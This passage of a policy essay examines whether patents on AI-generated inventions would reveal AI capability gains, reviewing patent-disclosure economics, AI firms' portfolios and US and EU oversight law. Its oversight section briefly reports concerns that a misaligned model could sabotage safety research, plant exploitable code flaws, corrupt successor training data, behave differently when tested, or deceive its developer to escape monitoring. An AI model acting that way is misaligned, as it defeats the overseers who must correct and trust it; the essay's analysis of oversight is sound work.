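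In an earlier version of the study, Furman and colleagues (2018) reported that the benefit of a nearby library disappeared once the internet arrived. This makes sense if the benefit came from access to patents, because people could then read them at home. The 18% figure therefore describes the gain from making patents much easier to reach, which is smaller than the difference between publishing an invention and never publishing it.

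### Publication after 18 months

The 18-month publication rule comes from the American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 and covers US applications filed from 29 November 2000. Before that, the public had to wait for the grant to read an application, which took about three and a half years on average in 2000. According to CEPR, a network of economists, 26 Nobel laureates had opposed early publication in a letter to the Senate, arguing that it would stifle new inventions.

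Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, studied 316,563 US applications from 1998 to 2003 whose owners had also applied for a European patent on the same invention. The European Patent Office already published applications after 18 months, so the European applications served as controls. After the US began doing the same, the US patents received 14.7% more citations over ten years relative to their European counterparts. They also reached their first, third, fifth and seventh citations 25% to 29% sooner.

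In this comparison, the US office was publishing information that anyone could already read in the European record after 18 months, so the researchers consider their estimate conservative. But part of the increase may reflect Americans finding a document more easily in their own patent office, rather than the release of new knowledge. The effect was larger for US patents with twins in Japan, where the other publication was in Japanese.

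Early publication also seems to have reduced duplicated work. Hegde and colleagues found less overlap between very similar patents and fewer abandoned applications. Lück, Balsmeier, Seliger and colleagues (2020) also conclude in *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication* that earlier disclosure reduced duplicated research.

The laureates' fear does not seem to have come true. Hegde and colleagues (2023) found that R&D spending at listed companies rose by 4% for each standard deviation of exposure to the change. The working paper version of the study equates one standard deviation to publication about 16 months earlier. These companies could still get patents, so the result does not show that a firm would welcome disclosing an invention it cannot patent.

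In *Patents and Knowledge Diffusion*, Baruffaldi and Simeth (2020) instead compared applications filed shortly before and after the rule took effect. They estimate that publishing a patent one year earlier increases citations by 12%, broadly consistent with the result from the twins.

Citations did not become more geographically spread out after the move to early publication, and the share from closely related technical fields rose slightly. Citations from patents filed through specialist patent attorney firms grew twice as much as those from other patents. Early publication therefore mainly reached people already following a field and attorneys who search patents for a living.

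Publication can also help inventors sell an idea. A company considering a licence can read the published description before it negotiates, so the inventor does not have to reveal a secret to a stranger. Furman and colleagues cite work by Deepak Hegde and Hong Luo, which found that inventors licensed their patents about 10 months sooner on average after the Act. The owner of a secret AI-designed compound would have no published description to show a laboratory that might test it, which could worsen the validation problem that Tomašev and colleagues describe.

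All these studies of the Act measure the effect of a delay in disclosure. The patents would have come out anyway, about a year and a half or two years later, whereas a trade secret may never come out. The loss from permanent secrecy could be much larger than 12% or 15%, but nobody can calculate it by extending these estimates, because technical information goes out of date.

### Whether anyone learns from patents

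Chien, in *Contextualizing Patent Disclosure*, argues that patents are hard to learn from because they are written in legal jargon and vague language. Applicants benefit from vagueness because it can support a broader patent and gives competitors less help. Examiners do reject inadequate descriptions, but they judge them by reading the document, without trying to build the invention.

Another objection is that engineers avoid reading patents. In the United States, a company that knew about a patent before infringing it may have to pay higher damages, so some lawyers advise engineers not to read them. Sceptics also argue that patent documents reveal little that would have stayed hidden, because firms tend to patent inventions that competitors could work out from the product. The legal scholar Benjamin Roin, whom Hegde and colleagues quote, concluded that patent disclosures play "an insignificant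 role" in spreading the benefits of research.

The legal scholar Lisa Larrimore Ouellette surveyed 211 nanotechnology researchers about their use of patents and summarised the results in an article for IPWatchdog (2013). She found that 64% had read patents, and that 60% of those who read them for scientific rather than legal reasons had found useful technical content. These results come from a field with a large scientific literature, where patents might be expected to add little.

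This shows that some researchers learn from patents, but not that most do. Even if every patent reader in the survey had been looking for scientific information, only about 38% of all respondents would have found something useful. People who already read patents may also have been more willing to answer. Researchers in biotechnology and chemistry use patents for technical information more than others do. Few researchers say that fear of legal liability stops them from reading patents.

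Ouellette also argues, in the abstract of *Do Patents Disclose Useful Information?* (2012), that "we require disclosure because we grant patents", not the other way round. This differs from the view of courts, which often describe a patent as granted in exchange for disclosure, and from that of sceptics, who reply that the public would have received the information anyway. On Ouellette's view, patents need another justification, such as encouraging invention, but once the government has decided to grant them, it should get as much useful information in return as it can. In a post on a draft of the article, Ouellette (2011) suggested requiring patent owners to answer good-faith questions from skilled researchers trying to reproduce an invention.

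This reply defends the disclosure requirement but does not help the case against the human-inventor rule. If disclosure alone does not justify granting a patent, the prospect of more disclosure does not justify extending patents to AI-generated inventions. Supporters of that extension would also have to show that such patents encourage invention or help bring inventions to market.

Another weakness of most of the economic evidence is that it relies on citations, which are a poor measure of learning. Examiners and attorneys add many of them, so an inventor may never have read a patent that her own application cites. Gross believes examiners added most of the citations in the wartime data, so he treats a citation as a sign that two inventions are closely related. This is enough to detect follow-on invention but not to establish where the inventor got the idea. Similarly, the large increase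 in citations from attorney firms after 2000 may not show that inventors learned more from patents.

The stronger evidence that inventors learn from patents does not rely on citations. Patent libraries increased the number of new patents and brought new technical words into an area. Secrecy orders reduced the number of patents with similar text. Together with Ouellette's survey, these results make it likely that patent documents have some value to other inventors, especially in chemistry. They do not show how much of the 30% to 40% loss under secrecy orders came from the missing documents.

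### How much applies to AI-generated inventions

The loss from hiding an invention is probably greatest in chemicals and materials. Patents there seem to be the most informative, and Ganglmair and Reimers found that firms in these fields responded clearly to changes in trade secret law. If a firm hides an AI-designed process for making a polymer, other researchers may lose a description they would have used. The loss is smaller for a drug molecule that competitors can analyse, and zero for a training method that its owner would have kept secret anyway.

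AI could make patent documents more useful than they were in these studies. A system that reads thousands of patents and explains them in plain language would reduce the problem of legal jargon, and Quinn's "super-fast followers" already use published patents this way. Other researchers would then lose more from each invention kept secret.

AI could also reduce the loss by helping rivals find the same invention independently, but those rivals might keep it secret too. For example, four companies could all know a process that remains unknown to universities and new firms.

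The third premise therefore holds in a moderate form. For inventions that firms would otherwise have patented, secrecy probably slows follow-on invention. However, the largest estimates come from forced secrecy around military technology, and no study has measured the effect for AI-generated inventions.

These studies are also about what other inventors learned, and they count patents, citations, licences and R&D spending. None measures whether regulators or the public learned anything about a technology's risks. Gross's work on words in books comes closest, but the word "radar" can become common without readers knowing what the latest radar can do. The wartime orders also hid inventions from the public while government officials could still read the applications.

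Economic studies generally treat more follow-on invention as a benefit, and it usually is. It can be harmful when the technology is dangerous, which is why the Invention Secrecy Act exists. A patent on a better way to automate AI research could help other companies build more capable systems without giving regulators any measure of those systems' capabilities.

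## Whether patents would reveal gains in AI capability

The argument's fourth premise is that patents on AI-generated inventions would contain evidence of how capable an AI company's systems are becoming. Denying these patents deprives people outside the company of that evidence only if the premise is true.

To test the premise, suppose that AI-generated inventions were patentable everywhere. The table lists five facts that an observer of an AI laboratory might want to know. A base model has learned to predict text from a huge collection of documents, but its developer has not yet trained it further for particular uses.

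| Fact | Would a patent contain it? | When would it appear? | Would the owner file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast the laboratory's base models improve | No, since this is a measurement and not an invention | Never | There is nothing to file |
| How much AI speeds up its research | No, for the same reason | Never | There is nothing to file |
| A new training method | Yes, if patent law covers the method | Usually 18 months after filing | Seldom |
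| How its research agents are organised | The design, but not how well it works | Usually 18 months after filing | Sometimes, if customers will use it too |
| A molecule or chip that AI designed | Yes, but not the AI system behind it | Usually 18 months after filing | Nearly always for a drug, often for a chip |

### What the patents would contain

The first two facts would stay out of the patent record whatever the law said about inventors. An applicant may include test results to show that an invention works, and these could hint at a model's abilities. But *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?*, a PatentVest (2026) study of OpenAI's whole portfolio, finds that the company usually promises efficiency gains in its patents without supporting data. The main exception is a patent on the speech recognition model Whisper, which gives details such as the 680,000 hours of audio used to train the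 model. OpenAI had already released Whisper in 2022, with a paper on how it worked.

A patent on a training method would be more informative. If AI agents found a way to train a model with 10% less computing power, the patent would have to explain the method well enough for a skilled engineer to use it, and the engineer could then test how much it saved. Having to disclose the method would also make its owner reluctant to file, because rivals train their models on their own computers and the owner could seldom tell whether they were using it.

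OpenAI has patented one way of organising AI agents. The agents record every action in a shared log whose entries are never erased. Each agent reads the latest entries and decides whether to add something, so the group needs no central controller. Someone building a similar system could learn from the patent. But an applicant doesn't have to disclose how many agents it uses in its own research, how long they work without human help or how often their results hold up, which an observer of automated R&D would also want to know.

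### What AI developers patent

The human-inventor rule does not prevent laboratories from patenting training methods that their engineers devise. If the leading laboratories seldom patent such methods, they would probably not patent similar ones devised by their AI systems, even if the law allowed it.

OpenAI filed no patent applications before mid-2022. By July 2026 it owned 69 patent families, groups of filings that cover the same invention in different countries or forms. It had filed 49 of these itself and got the rest by acquiring two startups, the chip company Rain and the database company Rockset. PatentVest estimates that the 69 families cover only 34 to 36 distinct inventions, because OpenAI often files for the same invention in several ways. Most of OpenAI's own filings protect product features, such as ChatGPT's memory and the video generator Sora.

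PatentVest concludes that none of the patents covers model architecture, pretraining (the stage that produces a base model) or alignment. This looks too strong, because its own list includes a pretraining method for models that turn text into numbers for search engines, a way to train computer-using agents from video, and a technique for making a small model imitate a larger system. So OpenAI patents some training methods, but the public record doesn't reveal how it trains its main language models. PatentVest attributes this to OpenAI patenting what competitors can see and keeping the rest secret. The illustrative model of patents and secrecy predicts the same division.

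Anthropic patents much less. It owns about 17 families, but PatentVest attributes only about one of them to Anthropic itself. The oldest came from IBM. Anthropic's own patent covers an agent that operates software through its normal interface, also a product feature. IFI CLAIMS's *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026) counts seven US applications from Anthropic in 2025 and 27 from OpenAI.

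Google files on a different scale, with 1,672 AI applications worldwide in the same count. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has 1,083 patent families in generative AI, more than any other US company, according to WIPO's *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity*. Neither source separates Google DeepMind from the rest of the group. Google has also patented fundamental research, including the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. But its researchers had described the transformer in a public paper in June 2017, more than two years before the patent office granted the patent.

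Chinese developers vary just as widely in how much they patent. Huawei filed 1,822 AI patent applications in 2025, second only to Samsung, and WIPO lists Tencent and Baidu among the largest holders of generative AI patents. Chinese companies file mostly in China, and Alibaba had only four US applications. IFI CLAIMS found no patents on DeepSeek's technology anywhere, but DeepSeek isn't especially secretive, since it lets anyone download its models.

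In *Our approach to patents* (2025), OpenAI pledges to use its patents "only defensively", as long as the other party does not bring claims against OpenAI or harm the company or its users. *OpenAI's patent licensing "promise" is not what it seems*, a 2024 article by the patent law firm MBHB, argues that these exceptions are too broad for the pledge to mean much. Either way, the patents serve to deter or fight rivals. They do this best when they cover features that OpenAI can see in a rival's product, so the company has little reason to patent its research methods.

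American law also discourages such filings. Foley & Lardner's *Global AI Patent Surge* explains that US examiners often treat AI methods as abstract ideas and apply the eligibility test inconsistently, whereas the requirements in China, Japan and South Korea are less strict. Some laboratories might therefore patent more training methods if US eligibility law became less strict, but relaxing the human-inventor rule would not change that law.

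### What counts of AI patents measure

IFI CLAIMS counted 107,279 AI patent grants worldwide in 2025, 83% more than three years earlier. WIPO's figure for the same year is higher, at over 435,000, because WIPO counts published patent families whether or not any office has granted a patent. Both figures count inventions about AI, so neither measures how many inventions AI systems made.

A count of AI patents would include an engineer's cheaper way to run a chatbot if her company patented it. The count would probably miss a battery electrolyte discovered by an AI system, because the patent would claim two salts in a certain proportion. It would include an AI-generated training method, but nobody could distinguish that method from one an engineer devised.

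WIPO's category for molecules, genes and proteins covers AI inventions that handle those types of data. It contained 766 generative AI patent families in 2025, up from 397 in 2024. The category would include a model that proposes new proteins, but an applicant might patent one of those proteins without mentioning the model.

Patent counts are also a poor guide to which companies have the most capable AI. SoftBank, a Japanese investment and telecommunications group, owns the most generative AI patents, with 2,985 families. China's state electricity grid company has also climbed high in the ranking, while Anthropic barely appears in it. In the United States, AI patent grants fell by about 7% between 2023 and 2025, even though AI systems improved greatly over those years.

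The dates are also misleading. SoftBank filed almost all of its applications in 2023, but they appeared in 2025. IFI CLAIMS released its 2025 figures in July 2026, when most applications filed after January 2025 were still confidential. The figures therefore probably count applications published in 2025, most of which were filed in 2023 and 2024. They describe where companies were directing their research a year or two earlier, although Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026) presents them as an indication of where companies are directing it now.

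### The 18-month delay

In early December 2026, the public can normally read only the patent applications filed before about June 2025. AI capability has changed a great deal since then.

One measure of the change is how well models predict text they have not seen before. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a record of this for OpenAI's base models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about what comes next, so lower is better. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options.

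Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the record for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity was falling by about 2% a year and is now falling by about 14% a year.

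At the new rate, 18 months of progress equals more than ten years at the old one. If OpenAI had filed a patent application in February 2026 on whatever caused the change, the public would normally see it 18 months later, in August 2027. OpenAI's own record appeared in November 2026, nine months after the change.

Other measures have risen even faster. On the reverse-engineering test that Mandel and colleagues describe, OpenAI's models went from solving very few of the tasks to solving more than half in four months. A patent application filed at the start of those four months would have stayed confidential for another 14 months after they ended.

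Companies also tend to announce product features before their patent applications on them are published. OpenAI filed an application on Canvas, ChatGPT's editing tool, three days before releasing it in October 2024, but the application wasn't published until 2026. PatentVest considers an application on chip packaging the clearest sign in OpenAI's portfolio that the company means to design its own chips. That application was also published in 2026, after OpenAI had announced in October 2025 that it was designing chips with Broadcom.

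Some patents appear sooner because the office publishes patents when it grants them. IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024) reports that OpenAI requested accelerated examination and received some patents within nine or ten months. Anthropic's patent on computer use took less than 17 months from its priority date, the date that gives it priority over later applications. But it appeared in August 2025, ten months after Anthropic had released the feature. A company can delay publication further by filing only in the United States and asking the office to keep the application confidential until it grants the patent.

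### What developers disclosed without patents

A patent cannot claim either of the first two facts in the table as an invention, but AI developers published evidence on both in late 2026.

Pachocki acknowledges that the perplexity figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but cites the urgency of agreeing on safety measures across the industry as the reason for publishing them. Pachocki proposes perplexity as a common measure for such agreements, including any that limit the pace of AI development. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the figures as rare transparency from a lab that keeps its models closed.

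OpenAI may have had commercial motives too. It had confidentially filed to go public in June 2026, and investors like evidence of rapid progress. It had not released such a record in the years when its base models were improving slowly. If companies publish mainly when their figures are impressive, their silence at other times is hard to interpret.

The figures also leave out much of what makes a model capable because they cover only pretraining, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. They show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and was far more capable. Nearly all of that progress came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason before answering.

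*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, a post by Ivanov on the forum LessWrong, estimates how much AI progress perplexity fails to measure. It compares downloadable reasoning models by their scores on an index that combines many benchmarks. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose 52% as fast as they did for the best downloadable models overall (confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models such as OpenAI's. If it does, someone who tracked only perplexity would miss about half of the progress.

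Comparing laboratories is harder still. Models split text into units differently and learn from different data, and both affect perplexity. OpenAI's test sample comes from its own code, so outsiders presumably can't repeat the measurement. The sample is also small, and according to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but has called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures.

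Google DeepMind published evidence on the second fact, how much AI speeds up research. According to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the laboratory reported no significant acceleration of its own AI progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The following month, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, had said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The two accounts may refer to different periods or kinds of help, but outsiders cannot easily tell. A laboratory facing possible regulation also has an obvious reason to report that its research is not accelerating.

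METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on extensive access to the company. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence.

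Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's published assessment of the risk from automated R&D and judged that the assessment did not adequately support its conclusion. The assessment relied partly on a survey on the use of AI models. METR considered the sample too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much, and noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Without METR's review, readers would have had only Anthropic's interpretation.

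OpenAI also published algorithms that its AI systems had found. Andreas Maier describes two of them in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026) and *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (December 2026). In October, OpenAI published a way to multiply two n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 steps, down from about n^2.37 for the best earlier method. In November, it proved that no method can do better. It also published faster algorithms for the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies, and then proved how far they can be improved.

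These publications are strong evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do, because anyone with enough skill can check a proof. But a proof doesn't show how much help the AI system had or how many other problems it failed to solve. The publications appeared much sooner than a patent application would have, and the human-inventor rule didn't deprive the public of any disclosure here, because bare algorithms are generally unpatentable anyway. OpenAI gained publicity and may have given up little. Earlier record-setting methods for multiplying matrices were faster only for matrices far larger than anyone uses, and the same may be true of the new one. OpenAI would give up much more by publishing an algorithm that cut the cost of training its own models.

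Outsiders can sometimes measure such failures themselves. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether leading models could invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper the models had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time. This is more direct evidence about automated AI research than any patent would be. But the researchers could test only models they had access to, and laboratories often use more capable ones internally.

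### What patents could still add

These disclosures depend on what each company chooses to release and when. The best argument that the patent record would still help is that patent disclosure follows rules.

Patents are easier to search and compare than company announcements because each has dates, a named applicant, a technical description and numbered claims, and patent offices sort them by subject. An analyst can therefore examine a company's whole public portfolio. PatentVest did this for OpenAI and found an application for AI assistants that make arrangements with other people's assistants, although OpenAI had released no matching product.

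Patent offices also keep what they publish, while a company can change or delete a web page. OpenAI's statement on patents is dated 4 February 2025, but MBHB quoted the same pledge in October 2024, so OpenAI made it months before the date on the page.

An applicant who describes an invention inadequately can lose the patent, while a company that publishes a vague account of its research faces no comparable penalty. However, the penalty for applicants doesn't cover what they leave out about the AI system that found the invention.

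Patents can also make companies more willing to share information. If Anthropic held enforceable patents on its training methods, it might worry less about helping competitors and remove less evidence from METR's reports. This peripheral disclosure could in principle reveal facts about AI capability that patents themselves cannot contain. But it would work only if Anthropic could detect and stop rivals that used its methods in private, which seems unlikely. Some of the evidence, such as measurements of progress, might also help competitors without describing anything Anthropic could patent.

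At present, patents mostly don't cover companies that publish little. IFI CLAIMS found no AI patents or applications from xAI, and Anthropic has very few of its own. Patents add more information about companies such as Huawei, which file in large numbers whether or not they announce their research.

The patent record could be much more useful if applicants could patent AI-generated inventions but had to declare them as such, because analysts could then count them. A sharp rise in one company's declarations would be evidence that its research was becoming more automated. The count would arrive late and omit everything the company kept secret, including most training methods. It would also depend on honest declarations, but companies would have less reason to hide an AI system's role if admitting it no longer meant losing the patent. Allowing the patents without requiring declarations would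 not produce this count.

### Drugs, materials and chips

The premise that patents would reveal gains in AI capability is more plausible outside AI research. Drug companies depend on patents, so if the human-inventor rule stopped a company from applying for a patent on an AI-designed molecule, the public would lose a description of something an AI system had achieved. In practice, though, the company can often name a human inventor and apply anyway.

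The 18-month delay before a patent application is published also matters less for drugs than for AI training methods. A new drug spends years in clinical trials, so the application may still be one of the first public descriptions of the molecule, whereas a new training method could be obsolete by the time its application appears.

A patent on a molecule is only indirect evidence of AI capability. Chemists could judge how unusual the structure is and how well it performs in the reported tests. They would need other sources to learn whether an AI system proposed it and how many candidates failed first. Companies that sell AI drug discovery often announce the system's role to attract investors and partners, so the patent would mainly help others check what the molecule is.

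In materials, the human-inventor rule would mainly hide AI-designed manufacturing processes, which are easier to keep secret than the materials themselves. The rule is most likely to conceal something a patent would have revealed in this field, because chemicals and materials firms responded clearly to stronger trade secret laws. Patents on these processes would give observers evidence that AI systems can improve industrial processes, but would not measure how quickly the systems are getting better at it.

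Chips fall in between, because a specialist can examine the layout of a finished chip under a microscope, but not the AI system that arranged it or the alternatives it rejected. OpenAI's application on chip packaging describes small relay circuits that let a processor reach more memory than the usual distance limits allow. An observer can learn something about future AI capability from such a patent, because better chips allow a developer to train larger models. The observer would learn just as much if engineers had designed the packaging without AI.

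## What secrecy means for oversight of dangerous research automation

The argument's fifth premise is that losing the evidence in patents makes dangerous research automation harder to oversee. Even weak evidence of AI capability would be useful if regulators had nothing better. Most of the concern is about two kinds of research. In AI research, AI systems could help build more capable systems, which would then help build their own successors. In research with weapons potential, such as work on pathogens or toxic chemicals, an AI system could find something that lets a few people harm many. In either field, a company could make a large advance before anyone outside it could judge the risk.

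### AI systems that companies use internally

Internal deployment is a developer's use of an AI system inside its own organisation, whether or not it ever releases the system. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why this can be riskier than a public release. Companies often use internal versions of their models that comply with any request. An internal system may also be able to change the company's code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. Users and outside researchers soon find faults in a released system, but they can't examine one they have no access to.

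A system that does AI research can also affect later systems. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that a misaligned or compromised model could manipulate safety research, put exploitable flaws into code or corrupt the data used to train its successor.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, March 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations, conducted in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who clearly addressed whether companies would release models capable of AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal and 20% expected companies to release them. The rest thought it would depend on the company or on government intervention.

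The figure in the study's abstract is higher, with 17 of the 25 expecting companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. The difference may arise because this is a weaker prediction, which could hold even if a company still released some of these systems. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of what AI researchers in general think. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, chose some of them because they had published on self-improving AI, and used an AI model to sort the answers into categories.

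Patents were not among the common reasons interviewees gave for releasing or withholding such a model. In 12 interviews, researchers said that release would help competitors. In ten, they said that a company might gain more by using its limited computing power for its own research than by serving customers. The main reason they gave for release, also in ten interviews, was the need for revenue and investment. A company that wants to save its computing power for research will do so whatever patent law says about inventors.

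So far, companies seem to keep most models internal only for a short time. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that in early 2026 the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in 2023. If the lead stays this short, the public will learn fairly quickly what a new model can do, but the release won't show how the company uses the model in its own research or how much faster that research has become.

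### What regulators know and what the public knows

Oversight doesn't require everyone to have the same information. Public visibility is what anyone outside a company can learn about its technology, while regulatory visibility is what a government body or appointed evaluator can learn, possibly in confidence. When Field and colleagues' interviewees spoke of keeping models internal, they generally meant withholding them from the public, not necessarily from governments.

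A company can keep a technique secret from its rivals while giving a regulator full details. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which reviews drug companies' manufacturing methods and keeps them confidential. Even when a training method is published, a regulator may still not know which companies use it or what they have built with it.

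Secrecy orders on patent applications let officials read the description of an invention while withholding it from the public. Thousands of these orders have been issued, which shows that a government can collect detailed technical information this way on a large scale, but the orders also slowed follow-on invention.

They are much weaker evidence that such a system makes research safer. A secrecy order stops information from spreading, but it does not limit what the inventor does in the laboratory. The patent application describes one invention and need not reveal how capable the inventor's AI systems are. The government also learns only about inventions for which somebody files an application. A company with an AI-generated invention that it cannot patent has little reason to file, so the human-inventor rule could keep information from the government as well as from the public.

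Some inventions are better kept from the public. Suppose an AI system discovers a cheaper way to make a highly toxic industrial chemical. A patent must describe the process well enough for any skilled chemist to repeat it, including one who wants to poison people. A confidential report would let a regulator assess the danger without revealing the process to anyone else.

Publishing a better way to automate AI research could also increase the risk, because more companies could use it. Even information that reveals no technique can increase the risk. Charnock and colleagues note that if a company disclosed a large shift of computing power towards internal research, its competitors might speed up their own. A detailed account of how a company monitors its AI agents might also help someone, or the agents themselves, evade the monitoring.

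A measurement of AI capability is usually safer to publish than a technique. For example, outsiders could see from OpenAI's perplexity record how fast its base models were improving, but not how to build one. Patents disclose techniques and seldom measure progress, so patenting the most dangerous research would often publish the information that is riskiest to spread and leave out what a regulator most needs.

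With confidential reporting, the public cannot tell whether the regulator is doing its job. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* proposes different disclosures for different audiences. For the toxic chemical, the regulator could receive the process, while the public could learn that a company had reported a hazard and how the regulator responded.

### How trade secrecy hinders oversight

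Companies do not always accept confidential disclosure. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes a North Carolina law that required makers of electronic voting machines to place their source code with an agent approved by the state elections board, where competitors would not have seen it. Diebold, a manufacturer, still refused in 2005, fought the requirement in court and eventually withdrew from the state.

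A regulator that tests only the finished product can miss what a company has hidden inside it. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to perform differently in emissions tests than on the road, and outsiders could not inspect the software because it was proprietary. Testing an AI model through its normal interface has a similar limitation, because the model may behave differently when its developer uses it internally with other permissions and fewer safeguards.

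Claims of trade secrecy are also hard to check, because someone has to examine an algorithm to decide whether it qualifies, and the company can refuse on the grounds that it is secret. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes a New Jersey case in which the court ordered the maker of a breathalyser to disclose the device's code. The code turned out to consist mainly of general algorithms that arguably were not trade secrets. A function for detecting catastrophic errors was also switched off, so the device could appear to work while running invalid code.

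*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* argues that regulators should not take such claims at face value, because companies can use secrecy to hide poor decisions as well as valuable inventions. Secrecy benefits society only if disclosure would prevent the company from recovering its investment. The article is about algorithms that make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan. Its argument is weaker for a training method that competitors could copy at once, but much stronger for facts that would help them very little, such as how often a human reviews an AI agent's work.

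Losing patents could weaken oversight directly if AI companies respond to the human-inventor rule by making more employees sign confidentiality agreements, as small companies appear to have done after the *Alice* decision. Fewer people would then feel free to warn the public. Christopher Wylie, who revealed how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested millions of Facebook profiles, risked liability for breaking his confidentiality agreement.

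In the US, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity from liability for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers disclosure in a court filing under seal. The secret stays hidden from competitors, so the company has little legitimate reason to object.

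The immunity covers only suspected violations of law. Suppose an engineer sees that AI agents have begun to redesign a company's training process with almost no human review. If no law forbids this or requires the company to report it, she may have no violation to disclose. But if the company has told California that people review every change, she may well have one. The immunity becomes more useful as the law requires more of AI developers.

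US agencies have long handled companies' trade secrets. The Securities and Exchange Commission protects confidential business information, and the Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets from public release. If the government improperly disclosed a secret, its owner could sue for compensation under the Fifth Amendment. Trade secret law is therefore not a good reason to refuse to tell a regulator about dangerous research, though a company might still fear leaks.

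### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act does not clearly state whether it covers internal deployment, which Pistillo treats as an open question. The Act applies to a company that puts an AI system "into service" in the EU, which includes supplying it for the company's own use. Under one of the recitals, the introductory passages that help courts interpret the law, a model counts as on the market once its developer has built it into a system in service. A US developer that gave an internal coding agent to staff in its Paris office might therefore have to comply.

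Parts of the Act also weigh against coverage. It exempts AI that a company develops and uses only for scientific research and development, as well as research and testing before a system goes into service. The same recital excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Kwon and Casper think that speeding up commercial model development should not count as scientific research, but the boundary is untested.

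The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, covers automated research more fully. It lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Developers that sign must submit a report on each of their most advanced models, describing how they use it to develop other models. They must also describe in general terms how they plan to improve it over the next six months, including by using other AI systems.

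According to Kwon and Casper, however, a developer must submit this report only when it places the model on the market. For a model that stays internal, regulators would mainly receive the company's general safety framework and reports of serious incidents. The Act requires officials to protect the trade secrets they receive, so a company cannot withhold a required fact from them just because it is commercially valuable, though it can leave such facts out of its published summaries.

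### What US law requires

Under the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53), large developers of the most advanced models must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must also publish a framework that explains how they handle this risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that they may redact the framework to protect trade secrets.

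An earlier version of the bill would have made the internal risk assessments public, but lawmakers removed this requirement and made the summaries confidential, according to a California Assembly legislative analysis. They also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is very little for a company that spends billions on computing.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A training method that doubled the speed of AI research would not be a catastrophic risk in itself. The company would have to include it in the summary only if its own assessment linked the method to such an outcome.

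Companies must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. According to Mayer Brown (2025), these incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The report must give only the incident's date, a short description, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use. State officials may share these reports with other parts of government, but Goodwin (2025) explains that they must first consider the risk to the company's trade secrets.

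New York's RAISE Act is similar. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Every three months, large developers will have to send a summary of their internal-use risk assessments to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. They may redact trade secrets from the reports they publish when they release a model, but they must justify the redactions and keep records of them, according to the same article.

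New York goes further than California in some respects. Kwon and Casper note that it requires large developers to register with the state and report incidents within 72 hours. California has no register, but its law, unlike New York's, protects employees who work on critical safety risks when they report concerns. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the New York department's rulemaking and enforcement powers as broad. The department might use them to clarify points that both laws leave undefined, such as when a company is using a model "extensively" inside its organisation.

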